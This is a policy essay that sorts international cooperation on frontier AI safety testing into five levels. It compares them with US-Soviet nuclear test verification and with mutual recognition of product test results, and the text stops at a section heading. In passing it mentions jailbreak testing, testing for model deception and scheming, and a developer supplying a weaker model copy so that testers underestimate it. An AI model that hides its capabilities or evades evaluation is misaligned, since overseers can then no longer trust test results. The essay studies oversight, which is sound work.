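# Graded levels of cross-border cooperation on frontier AI safety testing

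## Five levels of cooperation on AI safety testing

Governments test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and since 2023 some of them have done part of this work together. This section divides such cooperation into five levels, from least to most extensive. A government can (1) publish its test methods online, (2) admit foreign observers, (3) test the same model as a partner country and compare results, (4) share a fixed set of test questions, or (5) accept a foreign test result in place of its own. This ordering is a tool of analysis, and no government has adopted it.

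The models concerned are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time.

### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured, safety-relevant test of what a model can do or how it behaves. It has four parts: a set of tasks, elicitation, scoring and a report. Much of the official vocabulary for these parts comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

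The tasks, or test items, are single questions or problems. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and effort a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model that refuses or misreads a badly worded request will look weaker than it is, but a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises can overestimate the model's ability. The Network therefore advises testers to divide their items into three sets: a handful to explore by hand, a large set (typically 70 to 80%) for tuning prompts and settings, and a remainder that nobody looks at until the final run.

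Scoring can be as simple as checking an answer against a key. For open-ended tasks, a second AI model often does the grading, and the tester compares a sample of its grades with human ones. The tester also has to choose between measuring whether the model solved a task at least once in ten attempts and measuring the share of the ten attempts that succeeded. The report should then give the scores with their margins of error, the exact version of the model, the settings, and whether its safeguards were on. The January 2026 draft guidance from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the process in much the same way, into choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's own document leaves out the interpretation of results, so two governments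 can follow it exactly and still disagree about whether a score is alarming.

In July 2026, for example, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI (CAISI, 2026). In one task, The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The two institutes cautioned that nobody defends the simulated network and that the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. They had also switched off the safeguards of the closed US models to measure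 their maximum capability.

The figure of 17 steps depends on the tester as well as the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which covers a model that the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, reports that performance on the same network was still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget, so a tester with less money would honestly have reported a lower number. Results also differ between versions of the same model. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

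### Who tests, and with what access

Developers test their own models first. OpenAI, for example, describes internal and external "jailbreak" testing of GPT-6 Astra (attempts to bypass the model's safeguards with prompts). Private evaluators form a second group. In a 2026 commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Marta Granados Hernández mentions METR in Berkeley, which specialises in testing whether models can copy themselves and spread, and Apollo Research in London, which tests for deception and scheming.

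The third group, testing institutes, matters most for relations between states. These are government bodies that evaluate advanced AI, and they can draw on national security information that companies lack. The British evaluations began in November 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The other members of the Network are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and Granados Hernández counts later institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China. The institutes' names change often. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among AISI's partners, apparently CAISI under a new name.

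What a tester can find out depends heavily on access, and three kinds matter here.

A tester using the public interface sees what any customer sees. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards may hide the model's full capabilities, and that query limits may leave too few runs for sound statistics. The model has also already been released, so any warning comes late.

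With pre-release access, the developer lets the tester query the model before launch, sometimes in a version without safety training or with the filters off. Testers usually have little time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer can also change the model after the tester has seen it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's defences, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

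The deepest access is to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, inspect its inner workings and retrain it. A developer can allow some of this remotely while keeping the weights on its own servers. Other developers publish the weights, so a government can test the model without foreign consent. CAISI evaluated one such Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. A closed model belongs to a company, so two governments that want to test it must always involve that company.

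### The five levels

The levels differ in the kind of thing one country passes to another. The last column of the table shows what each level would look like if the test were The Last Ones.

| Level | What the governments do | What crosses the border | Imagined case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publishing methods | Each explains in public how it tests | Documents, sometimes software | One institute publishes the design of the simulated network and the scoring rule |
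| 2. Observer exchange | Each side's experts watch the other's tests without running them | People | A foreign engineer sits in on the ten attempts |
| 3. Parallel test | Testers in different countries evaluate the same model and compare results | Results | Two institutes each test one model's hacking ability and compare their findings |
| 4. Reference dataset | Several testers use one fixed set of test items and scoring rules to check that they measure alike | Test items | Both institutes run identical copies of the network and see whether their scores agree |
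| 5. Equivalence recognition | A country formally undertakes to accept another's test result in place of its own | Legal effect | The second country acts on the first one's "17 steps" and runs no test |

Levels 1 and 4 are easy to confuse because both involve sharing material. At level 1, a government can describe its method in full but keep the questions secret, since a model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on unseen ones. At level 4, governments share the questions themselves. Level 4 also differs in purpose from a parallel test, in which testers examine the same model, possibly using quite different methods. The purpose of sharing a reference dataset is to examine the testers by having them all run the same test.

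Real cases do not always fit these levels. For Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI published one set of scores under both names and did not specify which institute ran which tests, so readers cannot compare two independent measurements. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. Level 3 in the strict sense requires coordination, at least until the parties compare results.

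Level 5, recognition, requires a formal undertaking that a test done abroad will count at home. Officials everywhere read foreign test reports and let them influence their thinking, but that alone is not recognition.

States need not move through the levels in order. Two institutes can compare results on a model without having published their methods, and a country with no institute of its own could accept another country's findings. The level numbers also do not measure difficulty or danger, since a government could recognise a foreign result without any test items crossing the border. Advocates of cooperation have tended to present the levels as options to choose from. *Safer together* (2024), by the policy non-profit The Future Society, lists joint tests, staff exchanges and mutual recognition of evaluations side by side as things the institutes might do.

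### Four questions to ask of each level

The first is how much trust it needs, meaning willingness to rely on another side's honesty or competence without being able to check either. Suppose a foreign institute reports that a model reached step 17. The institute may have dishonestly left out its best runs. Or it may have reported truthfully on a poorly run test, with a clumsy prompt, a small token budget, or a hosting service that ran a degraded copy of the model. Confidence in an institute's honesty gives no confidence in its competence, or vice versa. A government may think an ally's new institute truthful but inexperienced, and a rival's laboratory excellent but under orders. The two problems also need different remedies. Getting the expected scores on a reference dataset is evidence of an institute's skill, but hardly any evidence that its next report will be candid.

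Reciprocity is the degree to which one side's step depends on a matching step by the other. It can be close to zero. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States did not need a Soviet secret in return because it benefited from preventing accidents on either side. Under the Open Skies Treaty, by contrast, members opened their territory to unarmed observation flights because the others did the same.

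Verification means checking another side's claim using evidence that does not depend on that side's word. Unlike evaluation, which sets out to discover something about a model, verification starts from an existing claim and confirms or refutes it. The two are easy to confuse because testers often receive assurances that look like checks. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That attestation was a second statement from the same source, whereas rerunning the test on published weights would be verification.

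The last question is reversibility, or how far a state can undo a step. The term has three senses that negotiators should distinguish.

A state can end its participation. It stops publishing, sends the observers home or declines the next test. This is usually quick.

However, a country cannot take back what it has disclosed, whether that is a technique another country's engineers have seen or a set of test questions that has leaked. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the instruction to "think step by step". Testers value it as an elicitation technique, but it also markedly improved models' performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their systems.

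The third sense is ending reliance on the other side's results. A government can formally revoke a recognition agreement quickly and then find that it has no testers, no test items and no arrangement with the developers. The Future Society's *Safer together* warns that if institutes specialise and rely on one another in critical areas, a political quarrel that ends the collaboration could be very damaging.

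### Allies and rivals at the same level

The answers to these questions depend on who the partner is. Bucknall and colleagues list four dangers in working on AI safety with a rival. The work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or create an opportunity for sabotage. Evaluation carries all four risks to some extent. Elicitation techniques can improve the rival's own models, and a precise test of a dangerous ability helps anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. A joint exercise may also require giving the other side privileged access to test systems and the model. For these reasons, they judge evaluation harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification research or writing common protocols, though they do not advise against trying it.

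Their ranking is by subject, which can matter as much as the level of cooperation. A foreign observer learns little that is secret at a test for false or biased answers, but at a test of cyberattacks may learn what the host knows about breaking into networks. An ally's engineer may well know this already through intelligence channels, but for a rival's engineer it could be the most valuable thing they learn. This difference matters for the United States and China, which have been discussing AI testing since May 2026.

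Between allies, the trouble tends to be over access to models. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust" and credited the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. Yet *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites a press report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. AISI could do little in the meantime, because it has no legal power to demand a model and depends on the developers' goodwill. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the September episode was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

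## 1958–1990: American and Soviet scientists measure each other's nuclear tests

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a nuclear explosion while the other side's scientists measured it on site. The two rivals had taken thirty years to reach that point, and much of the argument in those years was about how an outsider could determine the size of an explosion.

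### The experts agree, and new data upset the agreement

Scientists from eight countries met at the Geneva Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville describes the conference as effectively a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West, since the four Western countries sat as one team.

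The experts decided that policing a test ban was technically possible. They recommended a worldwide network of 170 to 180 control posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*. The main difficulty was telling underground tests from earthquakes. Their report, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would look just like an underground explosion of about five kilotons (one kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Inspection teams would have to visit the suspicious ones and search 40 to 80 square miles each time.

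President Eisenhower accepted the findings, gave particular weight to the Soviet experts' agreement with them, and offered to negotiate. Talks opened on 31 October. That month the United States was also carrying out the Hardtack II test series, and its seismic recordings cast doubt on the experts' conclusions about underground explosions. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that American officials heard the new data were considerably more reliable than those from Rainier, the earlier test behind the experts' report. Washington announced the revision on 5 January 1959, less than five months after the experts had finished. The Soviet negotiators then had to decide whether American measurements of American tests justified reopening a conclusion that both sides had reached together.

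Agreeing on a method, roughly level 1, had not given either side a way to check the other's data. The treaty the two countries reached in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

### A calibration error that looked like cheating

The next limit came on 3 July 1974, when President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It caps the yield of an underground weapons test (the energy it releases) at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not consent to it until 1990, but both governments said they were observing it in the meantime.

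A seismologist abroad estimates the yield from the size of the seismic waves. Stations around the world record the first waves to arrive, the P waves, and average their readings into a magnitude *M*. The yield *q*, in kilotons, then follows from a formula, which van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give as

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

where *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known size. The last term caused years of trouble. The United States had derived its formula mainly from its own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. Without a correction, a Soviet explosion therefore looks much bigger than it was. The Americans had already met the problem on their own territory: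 the Nevada formula turned an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965 into one of 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the scientific panel advising the US Air Force's monitoring service agreed that estimates of Soviet yields needed correcting but, to be safe, chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the US government's repeated accusations in the 1980s that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton limit. Neither man was neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed nuclear testing, and van der Vink for a consortium that ran seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But the Office of Technology Assessment (1988), the research office of the US Congress, also found that measurement error could explain the apparent violations. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing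 Treaties*, it counted about 10 Soviet tests out of more than 200 whose best estimates might lie above 150 kilotons, and about as many American ones by the same method. Random error alone would produce that pattern if both countries were testing right up to the limit.

Random error was a separate problem. The official uncertainty was a "factor of two", which meant that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons undetected. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or below, and it was just as likely to register above 600. Seismologists could shrink the error by combining measurements from different kinds of wave. If each of *Z* independent methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is e^(ln *K*/√*Z*), so three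 methods with a factor of two each give about 1.5. One of the most useful kinds, the Lg wave, travels through the Earth's crust and fades with distance, so the Americans needed stations inside the Soviet Union to record it well.

### Private seismometers and invited officers

In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, and the United States withdrew the offer because new US export controls covered the equipment.

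Some multilateral work continued. From October to December 1984 the Group of Scientific Experts, a body of the Geneva disarmament conference, ran a technical test in which 37 countries exchanged seismic readings. Participants sent short summaries of each signal, with details such as its arrival time and strength, over the world's weather-reporting network, and centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington pooled the data. The test was a useful rehearsal for a global monitoring system, but it required little of the participants, because each country ran its own stations and chose what to send.

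The breakthrough came from outside government on 28 May 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The American stations were to be within 125 miles of the Soviet site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC San Diego Seismologists*. The agreement committed both sides for only one year, after which they would decide whether to continue, as the project's co-director Thomas Cochran explained in *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*.

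*A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987) dates the first station to 9 July 1986. The Soviet Communist Party's leadership formally backed the project the same day. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) also ordered publicity, including an interview in *Pravda* and a television report from one of the stations. Soviet leaders evidently wanted the world to see the Americans there, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about reading the invitation as a sign of good faith.

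NRDC reported that the American government would let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites, on non-government land around the Nevada Test Site, only if they also agreed to watch a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the measuring method that Washington wanted Moscow to accept. The seismologists did not take up the offer, and NRDC prepared to run the Nevada stations without them. American scientists were working close to Semipalatinsk, but their Soviet partners could not inspect the Nevada sites.

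In one calibration experiment, the Soviets set off a chemical explosion equal to ten tons of TNT, and one of the stations recorded it clearly from 255 km away. In April 1988 the US Geological Survey and a university consortium took over the American side with public money. The programme grew into a network of stations across the Soviet Union, and American stations sent data to the Soviets in return.

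Military exercises also opened to foreign observers in this period. The Stockholm Document, which 35 states including the two superpowers adopted in September 1986, contains what may be the clearest rules for observer exchange (level 2) between adversaries. A state had to give 42 days' notice of any land exercise in Europe that involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. At 17,000 troops, it also had to invite observers, and each of the other states could send up to two. The host drew up the programme, briefed the observers and lent them equipment. It could examine their binoculars and did not have to show them restricted sites. The observers were there to confirm that the exercise matched its announcement and threatened nobody.

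Because a host with that much control could stage a reassuring show, the document also allowed any of the states to demand an inspection of an exercise it found suspicious. The host could not refuse, although it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. Invitations were obligatory once an exercise reached a set size, so states did not have to negotiate each one or wait for relations to improve.

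### The Joint Verification Experiment

By 1987 the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit had narrowed to how to measure the explosions. The Americans wanted CORRTEX and the Soviets wanted seismology. At the Washington summit in December the two governments agreed to try both methods on one explosion in each country, and signed the detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May 1988.

To use CORRTEX, engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens, and a formula converts the speed of the shock into a yield. The Reagan administration put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.3 and called the measurement direct.

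Van der Vink and Paine dispute that description because CORRTEX, like seismology, infers the yield from the motion of rock. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which part of the data the analyst uses. For an American explosion in granite with a known yield of 62 kilotons, 4.5 milliseconds of cable data gave an average estimate of 110 kilotons. A narrower window, which the analysts chose based on earlier tests in similar rock, gave 60. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismology could match CORRTEX once somebody had calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. It added that CORRTEX could supply the independent check on those yields, so the two methods could be used together.

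The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes how the two sides cooperated under heavy precautions. Forty-five Soviet staff were working in Nevada under a 105-page agreement. They lived in a government outpost and commuted 35 miles to the drill site. No American could enter the orange fence around their trailers without an invitation. A second fence protected the cables running down to the bomb, 2,020 feet below, with signs warning that guards could use deadly force. US Air Force transports also flew CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

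Moscow had agreed to consider on-site measurement only if the method proved "non-intrusive", meaning that it would reveal a bomb's yield but nothing about its design. The visitors therefore measured the shock wave in the surrounding rock and did not study the device. Each side could search the other's baggage, and on 17 July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates belonging to three members of the American team. The State Department said the three would not go back, and the experiment continued.

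The two countries exchanged some of the most valuable material before either explosion. On 28 June each gave the other the yields of five of its past tests, with geological data. The Americans also brought home rock cores from the Soviet site. "We have never seen Soviet yields before," said Troy Wade, who ran the American weapons programme.

The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August. According to a *Washington Post* report that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, a method the Americans considered unreliable, had measured the planned 140 kilotons. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit. The figures are compatible, because with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a true yield of 140 kilotons could register anywhere from about 108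 to 182. CORRTEX had performed as its makers promised, and the episode showed that a country testing close to the limit will sometimes appear to exceed it.

The public learned both of these figures from the press, but not even press figures were available for the second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, complained that the US government was still keeping the results of the experiment and the ten exchanged yields secret, although the Soviets did not object to publication. Independent scientists therefore could not check either government, although the two governments could check each other.

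The experiment went beyond level 2. The host built and fired the bomb, but both sides measured the explosion with their own instruments, as in a parallel test (level 3). The ten past yields served much like a reference dataset (level 4), since each side could test its methods against them. The arrangement was strictly reciprocal, with one explosion and five yields from each country, and it needed little trust. Either government could have stopped after August, though neither could have taken back the yields it had shared.

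### From the experiment to ratification

On the day of the Semipalatinsk explosion, the White House said that CORRTEX had proved effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The verification rules that followed were a compromise that gave equal weight to CORRTEX-type measurements and seismology. They also named three stations on Soviet soil for American use, two of which the NRDC project had helped establish. The Senate consented to the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990.

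The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment with making ratification possible. That seems partly right, because the experiment removed an objection the Senate had been hearing for years. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the objection was largely a pretext. In their account, the Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete test ban and used the long dispute over CORRTEX, which is useless for detecting secret tests, to delay one. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, supports this account. He wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". If Van der Vink and Paine are right, the two countries could have settled the technical question years earlier, and joint measurement succeeded when it did because both governments had come to want a treaty. The Soviet Union carried out its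 last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate vote, so very few tests remained to be measured under the elaborate rules.

### Small steps or costly ones

Two theories may explain how rivals get from suspicion to this kind of access. The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the first, which he called graduated reciprocation, in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He proposed that one side announce a small conciliatory step, take it unilaterally, and invite the other side to respond in kind. The step must not endanger the country's ability to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If it does not, the first side should persist for a while before giving up.

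The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), concentrates on what the other side can learn from a step. A gesture that any government would make, honest or not, carries no information. A step builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would find it too costly to take. Bayes' rule for updating a probability shows why. Let *p* be the observer's initial belief that the other state is trustworthy, *a* the chance that a trustworthy state would take the step, and *b* the chance that an untrustworthy one would. After seeing the step, the observer's belief becomes

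*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose *p* is 0.3. If both types would take the step with probability 0.9, the belief stays at 0.3. If the trustworthy type's probability is still 0.9 but the untrustworthy type's is only 0.1, the belief rises to about 0.8.

The theories differ on the order of steps. Osgood would expect early, low-risk measures to prepare the way gradually for risky ones. In Kydd's account, low-risk measures achieve little, and trust grows at the first step that a state planning to cheat would refuse, whether that step comes early or late.

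The Soviet test moratorium is a good case for testing these theories. In August 1985 Moscow stopped testing, offered to make the halt permanent if Washington joined, and kept it up for 19 months even though Washington did not reciprocate. The moratorium closely fit Osgood's strategy, yet the Reagan administration declined to join. Kydd's theory suggests this was because the Soviet Union gave up little by stopping. It still carried out 61 explosions from 1984 to 1987, compared with 62 by the United States, so even a government with bad intentions could have paused without losing much. The NRDC stations were a somewhat better signal, though there were no Soviet tests to record during their first seven months.

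Opening Semipalatinsk to measurement in 1988 was a sign of compliance that was much harder to fake. The explosion measured there proved little about past conduct, since the Soviets chose its size. But measuring it calibrated the site, which let the Americans use their recordings of earlier Soviet tests to correct their estimates of those tests' sizes. A government that had been breaking the limit for a decade would therefore have had good reason to refuse.

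Kydd's theory therefore seems to explain better what Washington counted as evidence. But the sequence of events, from data exchange to private stations to on-site measurement, looks more like Osgood's, and some participants remember it that way. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalled a "step-by-step process to build confidence and trust". The history cannot show which theory is right, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and changed Soviet policy on many fronts at once. The steps that risked little may also have had a practical value that neither theory captures, because by 1988 some American and Soviet seismologists had already run instruments together.

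### How far the comparison with AI holds

CORRTEX gave a yield of 155 kilotons or more for the explosion and the Soviet seismometers gave 140. Both were estimates of one physical quantity, so better instruments would have brought them closer together. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps in the simulated network attack, by contrast, depends on the tester as well as the model. Two institutes can measure the same thing by fixing the budget, prompts and tools in advance, but a determined attacker will not keep to those conditions.

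American analysts applied a formula calibrated on Nevada rock to tests in Kazakhstan and concluded that the Soviets were cheating. An institute that has refined its elicitation methods on its own country's models may similarly misjudge a foreign model, and then suspect the foreign institute when their scores disagree.

A nuclear test also destroys the device, and the treaty limited each explosion separately, so a good measurement settled whether that test was legal. The result of a model evaluation applies only to the version that the testers saw, because the model still exists afterward and the developer can copy or alter it the next day.

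Secrets are also harder to protect in AI evaluations than in nuclear tests. A cable in the rock could measure a bomb's yield without revealing its design. In an AI evaluation, the test itself is often the sensitive material, so an observer who sees enough to judge whether the test was sound may also see what the host wanted to hide.

Finally, geology helped the inspectors, because seismic waves cross borders and muffling them takes a great deal of work. The American Association for the Advancement of Science's *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988) cites an Office of Technology Assessment figure that fully muffling a five-kiloton explosion in salt would require a spherical cavity at least 43 metres in radius. An AI developer who wants a model to look weak can hand over a weaker copy for testing, and this produces no equivalent of a seismic signal for another country to detect.

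## 1981–2021: Governments accept test results from abroad for drugs, software and aircraft

When the Americans and Soviets measured each other's explosions in 1988, each government used its own instruments and drew its own conclusion. Under equivalence recognition (level 5), a government accepts a foreign test result instead of repeating the test. Governments have done this for decades with chemicals, radios, medicines and computer security products, mainly so that exporters don't have to pay for the same test twice.

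### How recognition works

Mutual recognition usually covers test results, and each country keeps its own rules. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) distinguishes two kinds. In the first, countries recognise each other's rules, so a firm may sell a product in one country because it is legal in the other. The paper identifies only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. The usual kind is the mutual recognition agreement, of which the paper counts more than 130. Under these agreements, a laboratory in the exporting country tests products against the importing country's safety rules. For example, an American laboratory can certify that a radio meets European requirements, and the radio then enters Europe without another test.

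Getting to that point takes up to seven steps, and their order varies between arrangements. Most of the details below come from the European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998).

1. The parties settle on a common standard. This can be a shared test method, or the importing country's own rules if they are precise enough for foreigners to apply.
2. A national authority accredits laboratories, meaning that it examines them and vouches for their competence. Under the 1998 agreement, the other side then had 60 days to confirm or oppose each laboratory.
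3. Foreign experts inspect the national authority itself, or go along on its inspections.
4. Laboratories test identical samples, or two teams of inspectors visit the same factory, and compare findings.
5. A trial period begins. For telecoms equipment it lasted 24 months, during which regulators had to examine the other side's test reports and respond within six weeks.
6. Acceptance becomes a legal duty. Regulators keep their emergency powers, however, and could still pull a dangerous product from the market if they told the other side within 15 days.
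7. A suspension clause provides a way out. A party that doubted a laboratory had to give its reasons in writing. Two joint committees then had ten days each to settle the matter, and if they failed, the doubting party could have the laboratory suspended. Ending the whole agreement took six months' notice.

Most of these steps test competence rather than honesty, which is harder to check. The most direct way to check honesty is the study audit, in which inspectors review the records of a finished test. The oldest arrangement described here came to depend on such audits.

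### Chemicals: accepting the data but not the verdict

In 1981 the OECD, which now has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted a binding decision on chemical safety tests. According to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*, members must accept data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, which are rules on data quality and integrity.

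At first, members had to accept foreign studies whether or not anyone had inspected the laboratories. According to the Government of Canada, the members agreed in 1989 to set up national authorities to inspect laboratories and audit studies, and they limited this duty to countries with such an authority. Today the OECD also evaluates the national inspectorates. A foreign study must therefore use the right method and come from a laboratory inspected by an authority that other countries have examined.

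Since 1997, countries outside the OECD have been able to join. They begin as provisional adherents, which must accept other countries' data before the others have to accept theirs. They know in advance that they will gain full rights once the OECD has evaluated their inspectorate. Seven non-members have completed the process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

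The OECD estimates that its whole chemical safety programme saves a net €309 million or so a year. *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a 2021 APEC case study, breaks this down into €317.9 million in savings minus €8.8 million in costs. The savings figure assumes, based on industry surveys, that without the programme a second country would refuse 30% of the data on industrial chemicals and 35% of the data on new pesticides and biocides. Nobody can check those percentages, so the total is a rough guide. The cost figure is much firmer, and the programme would pay for itself even if the savings were a tenth of the estimate.

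Members accept the data, but each still judges the chemical for itself. A government cannot demand a second rat study, but it can use the first one to ban a substance that its neighbour allows. If AI testing institutes adopted the same rule, a second government would have to accept Kimi K3's average of 17 steps in the simulated network attack, but could still decide whether that result was alarming.

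### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The European Community, now the EU, and the United States negotiated for four years before concluding their agreement to accept each other's test results in 1998. Business leaders on both sides had pressed for it under the motto "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". Most of its six annexes, each covering one sector, failed.

| Sector | Trial period | Outcome |
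|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another) | 24 months | In operation from December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | In operation from June 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | 3 years, then 2 more | Defunct in 2003 |
| Drug manufacturing | 3 years | Not in operation until 2017, after a revision |

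Correia de Brito and colleagues found that by 2016 only two of the six annexes were working, and that these two covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had expected.

The boats annex lapsed because it covered only safety, and the EU added emissions and noise to its requirements. The electrical safety annex failed because of a dispute over who would inspect the laboratories. Under that annex, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, was to rely on European authorities to visit laboratories in Europe. OSHA then received applications from 15 countries, largely in languages other than English. It rejected a number of them as incomplete or in the wrong language, insisted on making its own visits, and in October 2000 began asking for a fee. The European Commission, the EU's executive, considered this a breach of the agreement. Correia de Brito and colleagues think a working joint committee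 could have sorted out the paperwork, which suggests that the language of the forms was not the main problem.

The negotiators had tried to protect the package by requiring both sides to accept a representative number of laboratories for electrical safety before the telecoms annex could start. But telecoms went ahead without electrical safety, so the requirement gave the Europeans little leverage over OSHA.

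The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had even more work to do on medicines and medical devices. It felt it had to review the laws, agencies and inspection practices of every EU member state, and it wanted joint training and joint inspections before it would recognise any of them. It also complained of receiving too little money for the extra work. One official said the FDA had refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for the sake of the trade balance. The two sides never finished the trust-building exercises in either sector.

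Trade negotiators had made a promise that independent safety agencies had to carry out, and the agencies would take the blame if a foreign inspector missed something. The Commission noted in 2004 that "political agreements cannot guarantee their implementation" where an independent agency is responsible. It decided to negotiate more agreements of this type only if the two sides had first aligned their rules. A separate EU–US agreement on marine equipment, concluded that year, had been fairly easy because both sides already followed International Maritime Organization rules and could therefore accept each other's certificates for some 49 types of equipment.

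The successes also mattered less than they might seem to, because recognition is easiest for low-risk products, and regulators often accept the manufacturer's own declaration for those. In 1998, before the new annex had started, the EU began to allow such declarations for telecoms equipment, which made the annex much less useful to American exporters.

### Drug inspections, 21 years later

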